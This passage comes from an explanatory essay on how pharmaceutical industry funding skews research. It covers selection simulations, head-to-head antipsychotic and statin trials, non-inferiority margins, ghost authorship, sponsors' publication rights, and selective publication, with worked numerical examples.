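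A sceptic could still suspect that the money had unconsciously influenced the researchers. To show that selection could be enough on its own, Holman and Bruner built a simulation in which funding has no direct effect on anyone's beliefs or methods. It contains 20 researchers and two options, giving patients a drug or withholding it. The true success rate is 45% with the drug and 50% without it, so withholding the drug is better. The simulation then repeats these steps:

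1. Each researcher tries whichever option they believe is better. Without extra funding, they make between 50 and 100 trials per round, where a trial is one use of the option, such as on one patient.
2. The success rate that they tend to record depends on their methods. The simulation draws each researcher's rates at random around the true ones, so some researchers have methods that flatter the drug.
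3. Researchers revise their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with. They do this by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence.
4. The company funds every researcher whose methods raise the drug's apparent success rate more than a set margin above 45%. The money lets them make more trials per round.
5. In each round there is a 2% chance that one researcher leaves. The replacement copies the methods of someone in the field, and is more likely to copy a researcher who makes more trials.

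In a smaller, invented version, four researchers each give the drug to 75 patients per round. Their methods give success rates of 39%, 43%, 45% and 53%, and all four accept that the rate without the drug is 50%. Their pooled rate is 45%, so they correctly conclude that the drug is worse than no treatment.

The company's margin is 3 percentage points, so it funds only researchers who record more than 48%. The fourth researcher qualifies and can now treat 175 patients per round. If the first researcher leaves, the chance that the replacement copies the fourth is 175 / (75 + 75 + 175), or 54%, compared with one in three without the company's money. Suppose the replacement does copy the fourth researcher, and the same funding raises the replacement's patients from 75 to 175 per round. If the second researcher leaves next, the chance that the newcomer copies the flattering method rises to 350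 / 425, or 82%.

| Stage | Patients per round | Assessed by the flattering method | Combined success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No company funding | 300 | 75 | 45.0% |
| Company funds the fourth researcher | 400 | 175 | 47.0% |
| First researcher replaced | 500 | 350 | 50.3% |
| Second researcher replaced | 600 | 525 | 52.0% |

By the third row, the drug looks better than no treatment, although every researcher has reported honestly. The money made the difference at that stage. If the same replacement had arrived without any company funding, the combined rate would have been 48.5%, and the group would still have reached the right answer. (The full simulation is more complicated, because researchers who doubt the drug stop testing it and methods also affect the success rate recorded without it.)

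In the full simulation, even modest company funding made the group significantly less likely to settle on the better option, and larger amounts reduced the chance further. Funding had no such effect when all the researchers used the same methods. Even without a company, many runs in which methods varied moderately ended with every researcher choosing the worse option.

Public funding did not necessarily help. If a public agency supported the most productive researchers, it disproportionately chose those whom the company had already made productive, which left the group less accurate. The group did much better when the agency ignored company-funded work in judging productivity. Holman and Bruner acknowledge that real funding agencies might face opposition to such a rule.

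The simulation assumes that researchers begin with different methods and never change them, and that they accept each other's results without question. It also assumes that the company can tell whose methods favour its product, and that productive researchers train more successors. Nobody in the simulation can run a study that shows which methods are misleading, as the 1989 trial eventually did for the heart drugs.

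Regulation may weaken the first of these conditions. In *Bending Pharmaceutical Science*, Beyermann argues that drug approval rules limit industry's influence by limiting the variety of methods. If a regulator accepted only trials that counted deaths, a company would gain much less from funding scientists who measured heartbeats.

Companies' choice of which independent scientists to fund can also explain only part of the funding effect in drug trials today. According to Sismondo, roughly 70–75% of the industry's spending on trials goes to contract research organisations, which run trials for a fee, rather than to independent researchers.

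There is some direct evidence that companies select researchers. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* quotes a former drug executive as saying that it helps companies to "selectively support particular researchers whose point of view supports marketing goals". The article also describes laboratory research on whether a class of anaemia drugs might promote cancer. In 32 of 34 studies by researchers without industry funding, the drugs triggered signals in cells that could promote malignancy. None of the ten researchers whom the drugs' makers funded or employed reported such signals. Selection could explain this difference, but so could pressure on the researchers or a failure to publish unwelcome results.

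A company can also benefit from research it did not fund, by publicising only the favourable studies. Suppose a new treatment works in 55% of patients and the old one in 50%. By chance, about 26% of studies that give the new treatment to ten patients will record fewer than five successes, making it look worse than the old one. Weatherall and colleagues simulated a propagandist who passed only such misleading results to policymakers. Under many conditions, the policymakers became almost certain of the wrong answer while the scientists reached the right one. Policymakers who listened directly to more scientists were harder to mislead. Industrial selection would make the propagandist's job easier by increasing the supply of favourable studies.

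### Whether a skewed agenda is a bias

Every funder has priorities. A cancer charity funds research on cancer, not heart disease, and few people would call this biased. Bero accepts that sponsors can fund whatever studies they want, and *The Commercial Determinants of Health and Evidence Synthesis (CODES)*, a guide for people who review research, acknowledges that industry also funds reviews that answer useful questions. By Cochrane's definition, a study that nobody ran cannot be biased, and Hueper's asbestos research was not biased either.

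The usual reply is that the harm comes from what the literature as a whole omits. Readers tend to treat published studies as a fair sample of what researchers could have found, so if companies steer research away from questions with unwelcome answers, those readers will predictably err in the companies' favor. The cancer charity also leaves gaps, but it gains nothing if people come to believe that heart disease is harmless. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* likewise accepts that everyone has interests, but compares industry money to a megaphone that amplifies the interests that match the sponsor's.

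This reply seems right about the heart drugs, because doctors treated the suppression of irregular heartbeats as evidence that patients would live longer, and companies favoured studies that didn't measure survival. It is less convincing for the food industry's research on single nutrients. That research misleads people only if they take it as evidence about whole diets, or if nobody else funds the studies of diets that they need. Counting topics by sponsor does not show that either condition holds.

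Comparing the results of sponsored and independent studies may not reveal the problem either. Once independent researchers adopted the quicker test for heart drugs, their results would have tended to resemble those of company-funded researchers. The measured funding effect could then have shrunk even as the literature as a whole became more misleading.

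## Trials in which each sponsor's product wins

A company that does test its drug against a rival's still decides how to run the comparison. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) examined head-to-head trials of second-generation antipsychotics, the newer drugs for schizophrenia.

Heres and colleagues searched a medical database up to September 2003, added conference reports, and found 42 trials. Drug companies had sponsored 33 of these. The researchers excluded one because the company had no input into its data or reporting, and two because they had no abstract. In the abstracts of the other 30, they replaced the drug names with "DRUG A" and "DRUG B" and the doses with "x". Two doctors who did not know who had paid for the trials then scored each abstract on a six-point scale, from a strong preference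 for one drug to a strong preference for the other.

The sponsor's drug came out ahead in 27 of the 30 abstracts (90%), and the two doctors agreed on the winner every time. If the sponsor's drug had been as likely to lose as to win, chance would produce 27 or more wins about four times in a million. Peer review made no visible difference, since 19 of the 21 peer-reviewed abstracts favoured the sponsor. However, the scale had no middle score, so an abstract that described the drugs as about equal still counted as a win for the one with minor advantages. The 90% may therefore include some near-ties.

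Heres and colleagues sorted the trials by pair of drugs and found that the winner tended to change with the sponsor. Their title, which describes three drugs beating one another in a circle, is less exact than this finding because it includes quetiapine, which was in none of the five pairs in their table.

### How three drugs can each beat the next

If "better" means a larger average improvement on the same scale, in the same kind of patients and at the same doses, then olanzapine cannot be better than risperidone, risperidone better than quetiapine, and quetiapine better than olanzapine. If the first two are true, olanzapine must also produce more improvement than quetiapine. So if three trials produce all three results, either at least one result is wrong or the trials did not measure the same thing.

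Doses alone can create a circle. Suppose three drugs, A, B and C, improve symptoms by these (invented) numbers of points:

| Drug | At a good dose | At a poor dose |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 14 |
| B | 18 | 13 |
| C | 16 | 12 |

Each company tests its own drug at a good dose against a rival at a poor one. A beats B 20 points to 13, B beats C 18 to 12, and C beats A 16 to 14. All three results are accurate, but a doctor who read only these trials could not tell that A is the best drug when all three are given at good doses.

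This can happen without any intention to mislead. The evidence that risperidone works best at 4–8 mg a day came from studies in the mid-1990s, and Heres and colleagues accept that the designers of the earliest trials presumably did not have it. Trials can also differ in which patients they enroll and which outcomes they measure. One drug might reduce hallucinations the most while another causes less weight gain, and each could fairly win a trial that measures what it does well.

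Some of the contradictions are in the abstracts rather than the data. *Comparing Antipsychotic Efficacy*, a letter responding to Heres and colleagues, describes two trials of olanzapine against risperidone, one sponsored by each drug's maker. Both abstracts emphasised the greater efficacy of the sponsor's drug, but the drugs did not differ on most measures of efficacy. They did not differ on 21 of 25 measures in the trial sponsored by olanzapine's maker, or on 33 of 37, including the primary ones, in the trial sponsored by risperidone's maker.

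The drugs do seem to have an order of effectiveness. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* pooled 78 studies with 13,558 participants. Olanzapine reduced symptoms more than risperidone, and both reduced symptoms more than quetiapine. On this evidence, quetiapine's win over olanzapine is the false result in the circle.

### Statins and other head-to-head trials

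Bero and her colleagues found the same pattern in statin trials. In *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons*, they adjusted for other features of the 95 industry-funded trials, such as blinding and sample size. The odds of a favourable result were still 20 times as high when the newer drug's maker funded the trial (confidence interval 4.4 to 93), and the odds of a favourable conclusion were 35 times as high (7.1 to 168).

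The Pink Sheet, a trade publication, mistook the first odds ratio for a risk ratio and reported it as "20 times more likely". In the raw counts, the newer drug won between six and seven times as often when its maker funded the trial. The confidence intervals are also wide, so the exact odds ratios deserve little weight.

More than a third of the 192 trials disclosed no funding source, so hidden sponsors could in principle have produced the pattern. This is hard to believe, because Bero and her colleagues worked out that it would require makers of the older drugs to have secretly funded nearly all 29 of those trials that had favourable conclusions, and makers of the newer drugs nearly all 45 that had unfavourable ones.

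Taken together, however, the industry-funded trials did not differ clearly from the others in how often results favoured the newer drug. The two groups of companies had opposite interests, so their results partly cancelled out. Researchers who record only whether a company paid, and not which one, can therefore miss a large funding effect in head-to-head trials.

Maria Elena Flacco and her colleagues looked beyond single classes of drugs in *Head to head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored* (2015). They took a random half of the trials published in 2011 and kept the 319 head-to-head trials with at least 100 participants. Companies funded 182 of these, and those trials included 82% of the participants. Rival companies jointly funded a comparison of their own products in only three trials.

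The experimental treatment had a favourable result in about 82% of the industry-funded trials and 63% of the others, a risk ratio of about 1.3. This gap is much smaller than the one for statins, probably in part because Flacco and colleagues compared industry-funded trials with all others, whereas the statin figures compare trials funded by one company with trials funded by its competitor.

### Choices that can decide the winner

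Heres and co-author Leucht also read the full antipsychotic reports to see how sponsors might have gained an advantage. They knew who had sponsored each trial, so their judgements are more open to bias than the blinded ratings. But the choices they describe are specific enough for readers to assess.

Dose is the clearest example of a design choice that can favor the sponsor's drug. High doses of risperidone cause more movement disorders without working any better, yet several trials allowed up to 12 mg a day. In some, the minimum was 4 mg, so doctors could not go lower when a patient had side effects. Risperidone's maker used 2–6 mg in some of its trials, while its competitors consistently used higher doses. This difference is hard to explain by what was known at the time.

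Trials can also give the comparator drug at too low a dose. Several trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg a day, below its most effective dose of 20 mg. In trials that included treatment-resistant patients, the average dose of clozapine was often under 400 mg, although studies had shown good results at up to 600 or even 900 mg. The problem also occurs outside psychiatry. Bero and her colleagues cite a review of 42 trials comparing how well statins lower cholesterol, almost all of which used doses that were not equivalent.

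A company can choose a comparator that is weak on the outcome being measured. One trial in the antipsychotic sample compared the long-term effect on weight of aripiprazole with that of olanzapine, which is very likely to cause weight gain. Heres and colleagues consider it debatable to run such a trial when one drug is already known to have little effect on weight and the other a large one. The trial may measure the difference accurately, but it starts without equipoise. Rheumatology trials raise a similar suspicion. Pearce and colleagues cite a study of 45 abstracts of industry-sponsored trials from the field's American conferences, in which all 45 favoured the sponsor's drug.

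The choice of patients can bias a trial against an older drug. Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when companies began comparing newer drugs with it, so some enrolled patients might already have tried it without success. Including them would make risperidone look worse than it is in patients who have never taken it. Researchers seldom reported whether they had excluded such patients.

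The dose also has to suit the patients' symptoms. Amisulpride works at 50–300 mg a day for "negative" symptoms of schizophrenia, such as withdrawal and lack of motivation, but hallucinations and delusions require 400–800 mg. One trial comparing amisulpride with another drug enrolled patients with mainly negative symptoms but did not report how severe their other symptoms were at the start. If those symptoms were substantial, a low dose would have put amisulpride at a disadvantage.

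Of the 192 statin trials, 189 measured only surrogate outcomes, which are markers such as cholesterol levels that stand in for events such as heart attacks and deaths. As with the antiarrhythmic drugs, a better surrogate result does not show that patients live longer.

A composite outcome, which counts patients who have any of several events, can mislead readers about a drug's benefits. If a trial counts deaths, heart attacks and hospital visits for chest pain together, a drug that reduces only the hospital visits could win on the composite, and readers might assume that it also saves lives.

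Measuring many outcomes gives a drug more chances to win. Trials of how antipsychotics affect thinking often use a battery of tests. With ten independent tests and no real difference between the drugs, the chance of at least one statistically significant result is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Researchers can correct for this, but Heres and colleagues found that one group did so in only one of two comparable trials.

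The length of a trial matters because some drugs take longer to reach their full dose. Doctors have to increase the dose of risperidone and clozapine in steps, but they can start olanzapine at full dose. A short trial may therefore compare olanzapine with a drug that patients have only just begun taking at full dose.

Long trials can also mislead when only patients who respond in a first phase of up to eight weeks continue for up to a year. Suppose 60 of 100 patients respond to one drug and 30 of 100 to the other. The second phase compares only those 60 and 30, so its results don't reflect the second drug's much higher failure rate. The comparison also loses the benefit of randomisation, because the two groups of responders may differ substantially. This design is reasonable for studying relapse, but not for measuring how well the drugs work overall.

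One company-sponsored trial of ziprasidone against risperidone combined several of these choices. It excluded the 4 mg dose of risperidone, which Heres and colleagues considered the best dose, and continued for a year with only the patients who had responded. It also used a very lenient test of whether ziprasidone was as good as risperidone.

### How a wide margin produces a win

Most head-to-head trials are designed to show that one drug is better. A non-inferiority trial is designed to show that a new drug is not worse than an existing one by more than a set amount, called the margin. This can be a sensible goal, since a drug that works about as well might be safer or cheaper. But the result depends heavily on the margin, which the trial's designers choose. In the ziprasidone trial, the new drug needed to achieve only just over 60% of risperidone's effect to count as non-inferior.

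In a hypothetical trial, patients taking the existing drug improve by 20 points on average on a symptom scale. The company sets the margin at 8 points, so patients taking the new drug have to improve by at least 12 points, or 60% as much as with the existing drug. Each group has 150 patients, and individual improvements have a standard deviation of 20 points.

Patients on the new drug improve by 17 points, 3 points less than patients on the comparison drug. The standard error of this shortfall is 20 × √(2/150), or 2.3 points. The 95% confidence interval is 3 ± 1.96 × 2.3, which runs from −1.5 to 7.5. Researchers declare a drug non-inferior if the whole interval lies below the margin. The margin here is 8, so the new drug is declared non-inferior, which counts as a win for its sponsor.

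The margin is even wider than it looks, because part of the 20-point improvement may not come from the drug. If patients given a placebo would have improved by 10 points, the existing drug adds only 10, and the new drug could lose 8 of those and still pass. Regulators typically want a new drug to preserve at least half of the existing drug's advantage over placebo, which here would mean a margin of 5 points. The table shows how the choice of margin affects the original trial and a larger one with the same shortfall.

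| Patients per group | Shortfall (95% CI) | Margin of 8 points | Margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 3 (−1.5 to 7.5) | Non-inferior | Non-inferiority not shown |
| 400 | 3 (0.2 to 5.8) | Non-inferior | Non-inferiority not shown |

In the larger trial, the interval excludes zero, so the new drug is significantly worse than the old one, yet it still passes with the wider margin. If the true shortfall is 3 points, the drug has about a 58% chance of passing as non-inferior in a trial with 150 patients per group when the margin is 8 points, and a 14% chance when it is 5.

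Wide margins also save money. If the two drugs are equally good, a company needs about 100 patients per group for an 80% chance of success with the 8-point margin and about 250 with the 5-point margin.

Guidelines do not settle which margin to use. *Non-inferiority trials and margins in oncology* (2012) quotes a reporting standard under which researchers should specify the margin and "preferably" justify it on clinical grounds. *Methods of defining the non-inferiority margin in randomized, double-blind controlled trials* found that 42 (62%) of the 68 margins outside its main categories rested on expert opinion, a category that included thresholds the researchers themselves considered acceptable.

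Among the 2011 trials, 31% of those funded by industry used non-inferiority designs or the similar equivalence designs, compared with 20% of the others. Of the 57 industry-funded trials with these designs, 55 (96%) had favourable results. *Noninferiority is (too) common in noninferiority trials*, a reply by Soonawala, Dekkers and colleagues (2016), reports favourable results in 20 of the 28 such trials without industry funding (71%).

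Soonawala and colleagues did not find this gap in their larger set of trials, published between 1993 and 2009. Of 175 non-inferiority comparisons, 145 (83%) were favourable, with no important difference by funding source. They concluded that the non-inferiority design is "very safe" for anyone who wants a favourable result, whoever funds the trial.

Both findings about the design can be right, but the design does not explain the whole funding effect. Without the non-inferiority and equivalence trials, the 2011 counts include 94 favourable results in 125 industry-funded trials (75%) and 65 in 108 others (60%), so companies still did better in trials that tried to show superiority.

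### Why the usual checks miss these choices

Like an eczema trial that uses a scale that makes the drug look better, a trial that allows too much risperidone can pass every item on a standard risk-of-bias checklist. It can even pass the item on departures from the intended treatment, because the protocol allows the excessive dose. To spot the problem, a reviewer has to know how doctors should prescribe risperidone.

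The same applies to a wide margin or a poorly matched group of patients. A statistician might recognise that the margin is too wide, but only someone who knows the disease could say how much loss of benefit patients should accept.

The checks are still partly useful, since Bero and her colleagues found that properly blinded statin trials were less likely to favour the newer drug. But the association between sponsor and result remained after they adjusted for blinding, so better blinding alone would probably not remove it.

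### What defenders of the trials answered

Heres and colleagues defended much of the industry's work. They praised its large samples, careful data collection and regular audits, and pointed out that the nine trials they reviewed without company funding had nine to 113 patients per group. Most of the flaws they found were subtle, and they did not think the sponsors had set out to mislead anyone. They also stressed that they had no proof that any flaw had changed a result, since only repeating a trial without the flaw could show that.

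Their blinded ratings establish that the sponsor's product usually won. The list of design choices offers plausible reasons but does not show how much each one contributed. Flacco and colleagues similarly said they could not separate the effect of poor design from those of unpublished failures, more rigorous trials or companies' skill at choosing products likely to win. The economist Tamar Oostrom later compared trials of the same pairs of drugs to address this last explanation.

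Another defence is that independent trials have the same problems. CATIE, a large antipsychotic trial without industry sponsorship, found olanzapine the most effective of the newer drugs, but the letter about Heres and colleagues argued that three of olanzapine's rivals had been given at suboptimal doses. According to MDedge's *CATIE’s surprises*, the average dose of ziprasidone was 112.8 mg a day, when 160 mg would have matched the olanzapine dose. Also, 51% of patients assigned to olanzapine could start it without having to stop another antipsychotic, compared with 30% of those assigned to ziprasidone.

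Publicly funded non-inferiority trials have weaknesses too. *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials*, by Totton, Julious and colleagues, examined 114 of them. Applied Clinical Trials reports that most stated their margin but the statistical justification was often insufficient.

These examples show that independent funding does not guarantee a fair comparison, but they explain the funding effect less well. If researchers simply find it difficult to choose doses and margins, their mistakes should sometimes hurt the sponsor's drug and sometimes the rival's. But in the antipsychotic and statin trials, the sponsor's drug usually had the advantage.

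Companies have also attacked each other's trials to defend their own. *The Art (and Blood Sport) of Psychopharmacology Research* (Gelenberg and Freeman, 2007) describes two trials of risperidone against quetiapine that had different funders and, "no surprise", discordant results. Employees of companies that profited from risperidone criticised the methods of the trial that had found no significant difference on its main outcome. Sweitzer, Lazarus and Brecher (2007), who worked for quetiapine's seller, replied that the criticism was mainly an attempt to explain that result away. Both sides had an obvious interest, but rivals have the knowledge and motivation to find flaws that a checklist would miss.

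Even a consistent advantage can have an innocent explanation. A company knows its own drug better than its competitor's, so it may choose the ideal dose of its own drug and get the rival's slightly wrong. To avoid this, Heres and colleagues suggested asking the rival company for a suitable dose and schedule before the trial begins.

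## Who holds the data and who writes the paper

Even a well-designed trial can produce a misleading paper, depending on who holds the data, who analyses them, who drafts the paper and who can delay or block it. Usually the company and its contractors do nearly all of this work. Sismondo calls this arrangement "ghost-management", because readers see the names of academic authors but not those of the people who planned and drafted the article.

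Each task involves judgement. Staff who enter the data, for example, have to sort doctors' notes into categories. *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) mentions antidepressant trials in which staff coded suicidality as "emotional lability" or "hospital admission", so an analyst who sees only the categories will miss the suicidality.

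A sponsor that can see the results while the trial is still running can also stop it when they look favorable. Suppose a drug does nothing, and the company checks the data at five evenly spaced points, planning to stop as soon as the difference is statistically significant. A single check at the end would give a false positive 5% of the time, but five checks raise the chance to about 14%. Half of those false positives would go against the drug. Statisticians can correct for repeated checks, but readers who don't know about the checks can't tell whether the analysis needed a correction.

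Companies also have ordinary reasons to keep control. They have to report their results to drug regulators, and a trial with hospitals in several countries needs a central database. Control makes distortion possible, but it isn't evidence that it happened.

### Ghosts, guests and acknowledged writers

A ghost author contributes substantially to a paper but is not named as an author. A guest author is named but contributed little. Ghostwriting is ghost authorship in which the hidden contributor writes the text.

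Suppose a company statistician analyses a trial and a hired writer drafts the paper. The company then asks a professor who had no part in the trial to be first author, and she approves the draft after a quick read. If the paper names only the professor, the statistician and the writer are ghost authors and the professor is a guest author.

Unlike a ghostwritten paper, a paper with acknowledged medical writing names the writer and whoever paid for the writing, and the listed authors direct the work and take responsibility for it. But acknowledging the writer only changes what readers know. A company could still control every number in the paper while listing its statistician as an author and thanking its writer by name.

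### Comparing protocols with published papers

*Ghost Authorship in Industry-Initiated Randomised Trials* (Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2007) compared trial protocols with the resulting papers to identify ghost authors. The researchers started with 274 protocols that ethics committees in Copenhagen and Frederiksberg had approved in 1994–95. Only 102 of the trials had been published, and companies had initiated 44 of those. The researchers counted someone as a ghost author if they had written the protocol, run the statistical analysis or written the manuscript but were not named anywhere in the paper, including the acknowledgments.

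Of the 44 trials, 33 had ghost authors (75%, confidence interval 60% to 87%). The number of trials rises to 40 (91%) when it includes those whose papers thanked such people but did not list them as authors. Five protocols named the company employee who had written them. None of these five employees appeared in the published papers, although one protocol had promised its writer authorship.

The ghost authors in 31 of the trials were statisticians, so the 75% figure mostly reflects statisticians left off the author list, not unnamed writers. *Authors, Ghosts, Damned Lies, and Statisticians* (Wager, 2007) notes that the study based its definition only loosely on the criteria of the medical journal editors' committee. Those criteria require an author to contribute to the research, help draft or revise the paper, and approve the final version. A statistician who never saw the manuscript doesn't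 meet the last two, so on a strict reading she was not an author.

Gøtzsche and colleagues thought that whoever did the analysis should get the chance to comment on the paper and approve it. This seems right, because otherwise a company could keep its analyst's name off a paper by never sending her the draft.

The protocols also contain more direct evidence of company control. In 26 of them, the company was to run the analysis or write the report or manuscript, and none gave the clinical investigators a role in analysing the data. In three trials, clinicians did help the sponsor decide which data to exclude.

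Other estimates of ghost authorship are lower. A survey of authors found it in little more than a tenth of articles, but it relied on their admitting to it and was not limited to company research. *A portrait of commissioned literature*, a study of medical communication companies, cites Sismondo's analysis of a list of articles made public in a lawsuit. He found that communication companies hired by Pfizer had managed between 18% and 40% of the articles about its antidepressant Zoloft. These figures are all old and measure different things.

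### Rights to stop a trial or block a paper

*Begraensninger i publikationsrettighederne i industriinitierede kliniske forsøg* ("Constraints on publication rights in industry-initiated clinical trials"), a companion paper by Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, examines the sponsor's rights in the same 44 trials. In 22 protocols, the sponsor owned the data or had to approve the manuscript, and another 18 protocols had other constraints. The sponsor had access to the data as they accumulated in 16 trials and could stop another 16 at any time for any reason. None of the published trial papers mentioned these facts. Protocols from 2004 contained similar constraints on publication.

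Gornall reported in the *BMJ* that a national drug industry body publicly attacked the researchers and eventually accused them of scientific misconduct. But another group later found similar constraints in a much larger sample.

Kasenda (2016) and colleagues, in *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*, examined 647 protocols of trials with industry involvement, which six ethics committees had approved between 2000 and 2003. Of these, 456 mentioned an agreement about publication, and 393 of those (86%) gave the company a right to disapprove or at least review manuscripts. This category combines two very different powers. A right to review may only let a company correct errors, while a right to disapprove lets it suppress a result. (The same distinction matters for AI developers that ask to approve outside evaluators' reports.)

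Of the 268 published trials with an accessible agreement, 197 (74%) did not report the agreement in the paper. In 25 trials, the paper suggested that the authors had been free to publish, but the protocols for 18 of these trials contained restrictions.

Lundh and his colleagues examined who did the work in 69 company-sponsored trials that *The Lancet* published in 2008 and 2009. The journal requires authors to submit their protocols, so the researchers could compare the protocols with the papers.

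| Task | Sponsor or its contractor alone | Jointly with academics | Academics alone | Unclear or contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking patient records | 49 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Entering data | 52 | 0 | 1 | 16 |
| Storing data | 44 | 0 | 1 | 24 |
| Analysing data | 40 | 11 | 2 | 16 |

The sponsor had access to the accumulating data in 40 of the trials, and in at least 24 of these it could stop the trial for a broad range of reasons or without any constraint. All the academic authors had declared that they had full access to the data. But according to Lundh and colleagues, academics' role in the analysis was often limited to checking tables in a report the company had prepared.

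The sponsor's share of the work is high partly because the researchers counted a trial as company-sponsored only if the sponsor took part in managing or analysing the data. They excluded 12 trials that companies had fully funded but academics seemed to have run. If we include those, academics analysed the data alone in at most 14 of 81 trials (17%).

Even the 12 trials were not clearly independent. According to the papers on four of them, the sponsor was not involved in the writing, but the protocols gave the sponsor a part in writing the manuscript or a right to review or approve it.

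### The rofecoxib documents

Comparing protocols with papers can show that a name is missing, but not how the company chose the names that appear. Court documents from lawsuits over rofecoxib (Vioxx), a painkiller made by Merck, provided evidence on how names were chosen. Ross and colleagues reviewed these documents, most of them from between 1996 and 2004, in a 2008 *JAMA* article.

Bartz, in *JAMA article on ghostwriting medical studies*, describes how a company prepared manuscripts first and then recruited academics as authors, often listing them first and second. One document had the placeholder "External author?" where an expert's name would later go.

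The placeholder is good evidence that work on the paper began before it had an outside author. It doesn't show how much that author did afterwards, which could have ranged from checking the analysis and rewriting the conclusions to only signing the paper.

Merck denied any wrongdoing, according to Our Bodies Ourselves' *More Controversy Surrounding Merck and Vioxx*. The documents concern one drug and came to light because of litigation, so they are a poor guide to how common the practice was at other companies.

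### Recent trials and disclosure rules

Companies' involvement in trials now seems to be more visible. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 600 trials. Of the 303 funded by industry alone, 92% had at least one industry author, compared with 64% of the Danish trials from the 1990s, though the samples differ, so the comparison is rough. Across all 600 trials, 59% had an industry author, but only 4.5% had one as first author.

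Company analysts took part in 280 of the 600 trials (47%) and were the only analysts in 125 (21%). Of the 303 trials funded by industry alone, 37% had only company analysts. These 303 trials were more likely than the rest to have a publicly available protocol (92% compared with 72%), but only one had already made its data available to others, so outsiders could usually read the protocol but not repeat the analysis.

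Hopewell and colleagues explain that, under CONSORT 2025, authors should describe what the funder did, whether it controlled the final decision on any part of the trial, and any measures to limit its influence. If the funder had no direct involvement, authors should say so. One of the examples of good reporting comes from a trial funded by Merck. The article states that the company had a role at every stage from design to writing, and it identifies three employees and their tasks.

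Many papers fall well short of this. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 200 trials published in 2015, in which half the papers did not report the funder's role. Of 54 trials that declared only non-profit funding, 26 had undisclosed funding from a for-profit organisation.

A reporting guideline can't ensure that authors answer truthfully. Researchers found the contradictions in the *Lancet* trials only by reading the protocols, and even those were sometimes incomplete. Ten protocols referred to separate agreements about data ownership or reporting, none of which the journal had received.

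### Whether control changes the findings

Most of this evidence comes from documents. It shows that sponsors could have distorted trials, but not that the trials they controlled most tightly had different results.

The review of effect sizes by Nejstgaard and colleagues comes closest to testing whether a funder's control over a trial matters more than its money. It found exaggerated effects in trials with a high risk of funder influence, but no clear difference by who paid. A gap this large between the two estimates would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.02), which suggests that control matters more. But the estimates come from different sets of studies, which may also differ in the treatments they covered.

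The preliminary COMFIT result makes this harder to interpret, because *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials* (Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues) also found exaggerated effects when comparing trials only by whether they had commercial funding. Control could still be the cause, since companies that pay for trials usually also help to run them.

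A cruder test uses the 409 trials with any industry funding among the 600 highly cited ones. Conclusions favoured the sponsor in 93% of the trials analysed only by company analysts and in 87% of the others. The odds ratio is 1.8, with a confidence interval of 0.9 to 3.9, so there may be no difference. However, the comparison group included trials that company and outside analysts had analysed together, which could hide part of any effect.

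The difference by authorship is clearer. Conclusions favoured the sponsor in 91% of the trials with an industry author and 79% of those without one, an odds ratio of 2.9 (1.5 to 5.6). But industry was the only funder of 85% of the trials with an industry author and 30% of those without. The odds ratio does not adjust for this, so the difference may be due to sole industry funding rather than authorship. The paper states that its results do not necessarily prove bias.

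There is even less evidence on who writes the text. Gøtzsche and colleagues suggested that writing agencies' wish to please their clients may explain why company-funded trials so often recommend the new drug. But the study they cited compared trials by funder, not by who drafted the paper.

Individual cases can provide stronger evidence of cause, because researchers can compare the published claims with the underlying data. Sismondo cites an analysis of litigation documents which found that company employees were able to publish conclusions about the efficacy and safety of the antidepressant citalopram that the trial data did not support. Independent researchers also reached different conclusions when they reanalysed Study 329, an antidepressant trial in adolescents. These cases show that sponsor control can lead to misleading papers, but not how often it does, because people tend to investigate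 trials they already suspect.

*JAMA* began requiring academic authors to analyse the data independently, which might have provided a broader test. According to Lundh and colleagues, the journal then published fewer industry-sponsored trials. If companies sent other journals the trials they least wanted outsiders to analyse, comparing *JAMA*'s trials from before and after the rule would be misleading.

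A better test would give company analysts and independent analysts the same raw data from a random sample of company trials, with neither group seeing the other's results. Companies rarely release their data, so researchers would need the companies' cooperation to run this test.

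## Results that are left out or changed before publication

Companies have to give their trial data to drug regulators before they can sell a drug. Researchers have used the regulators' files to check whether published papers match the trials' plans and results.

The papers can differ from the files in several ways. Suppose a company tests a tablet for back pain and plans to compare pain after twelve weeks in everyone who enrolled. The tablet does no better than the placebo. If the company doesn't publish the trial for that reason, researchers call it publication bias. The company could instead publish the trial but present another outcome, such as sleep, as the main one, which is called outcome switching. Or it could report pain at twelve weeks but leave out the patients who stopped taking the tablets, because excluding them makes the difference from placebo statistically significant.

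Omitted or changed results are hard to detect from a journal, because unpublished trials don't appear in it and a paper with a switched outcome looks just like one that planned that outcome from the start.

### Twenty trials of a useless drug

Suppose a company runs 20 placebo-controlled trials of a drug that does nothing, and each trial has a 5% chance of wrongly finding that the drug works. On average, one trial will be positive, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Someone who sees all 20 trials will find one success and 19 failures, about what chance would produce. If the company publishes only the positive trial, readers will see a single trial, which succeeded. (A standard two-sided test splits its 5% between the two directions, so it would take about 40 trials to get one false positive in the drug's favour.)

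In 1979, the psychologist Robert Rosenthal imagined the extreme version of this problem, in which journals were filled with the 5% of studies that were false positives while the other 95% sat in file drawers (*In the Literature*, 2009).

The published trial would also make the drug look fairly effective. With 75 patients per group, a trial can be positive only if the drug appears to beat the placebo by at least 0.27 standard deviations. Among the false positives, the apparent benefit would average about 0.34 standard deviations, although the true benefit is zero.

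If each trial measures several outcomes and the company can present any of them as the main one, it will have many more successes to publish. The table assumes that the outcomes are independent.

| Outcomes per trial | Chance that a trial has a false positive | Expected positive trials out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1 |
| 5 | 23% | 4.5 |
| 10 | 40% | 8 |

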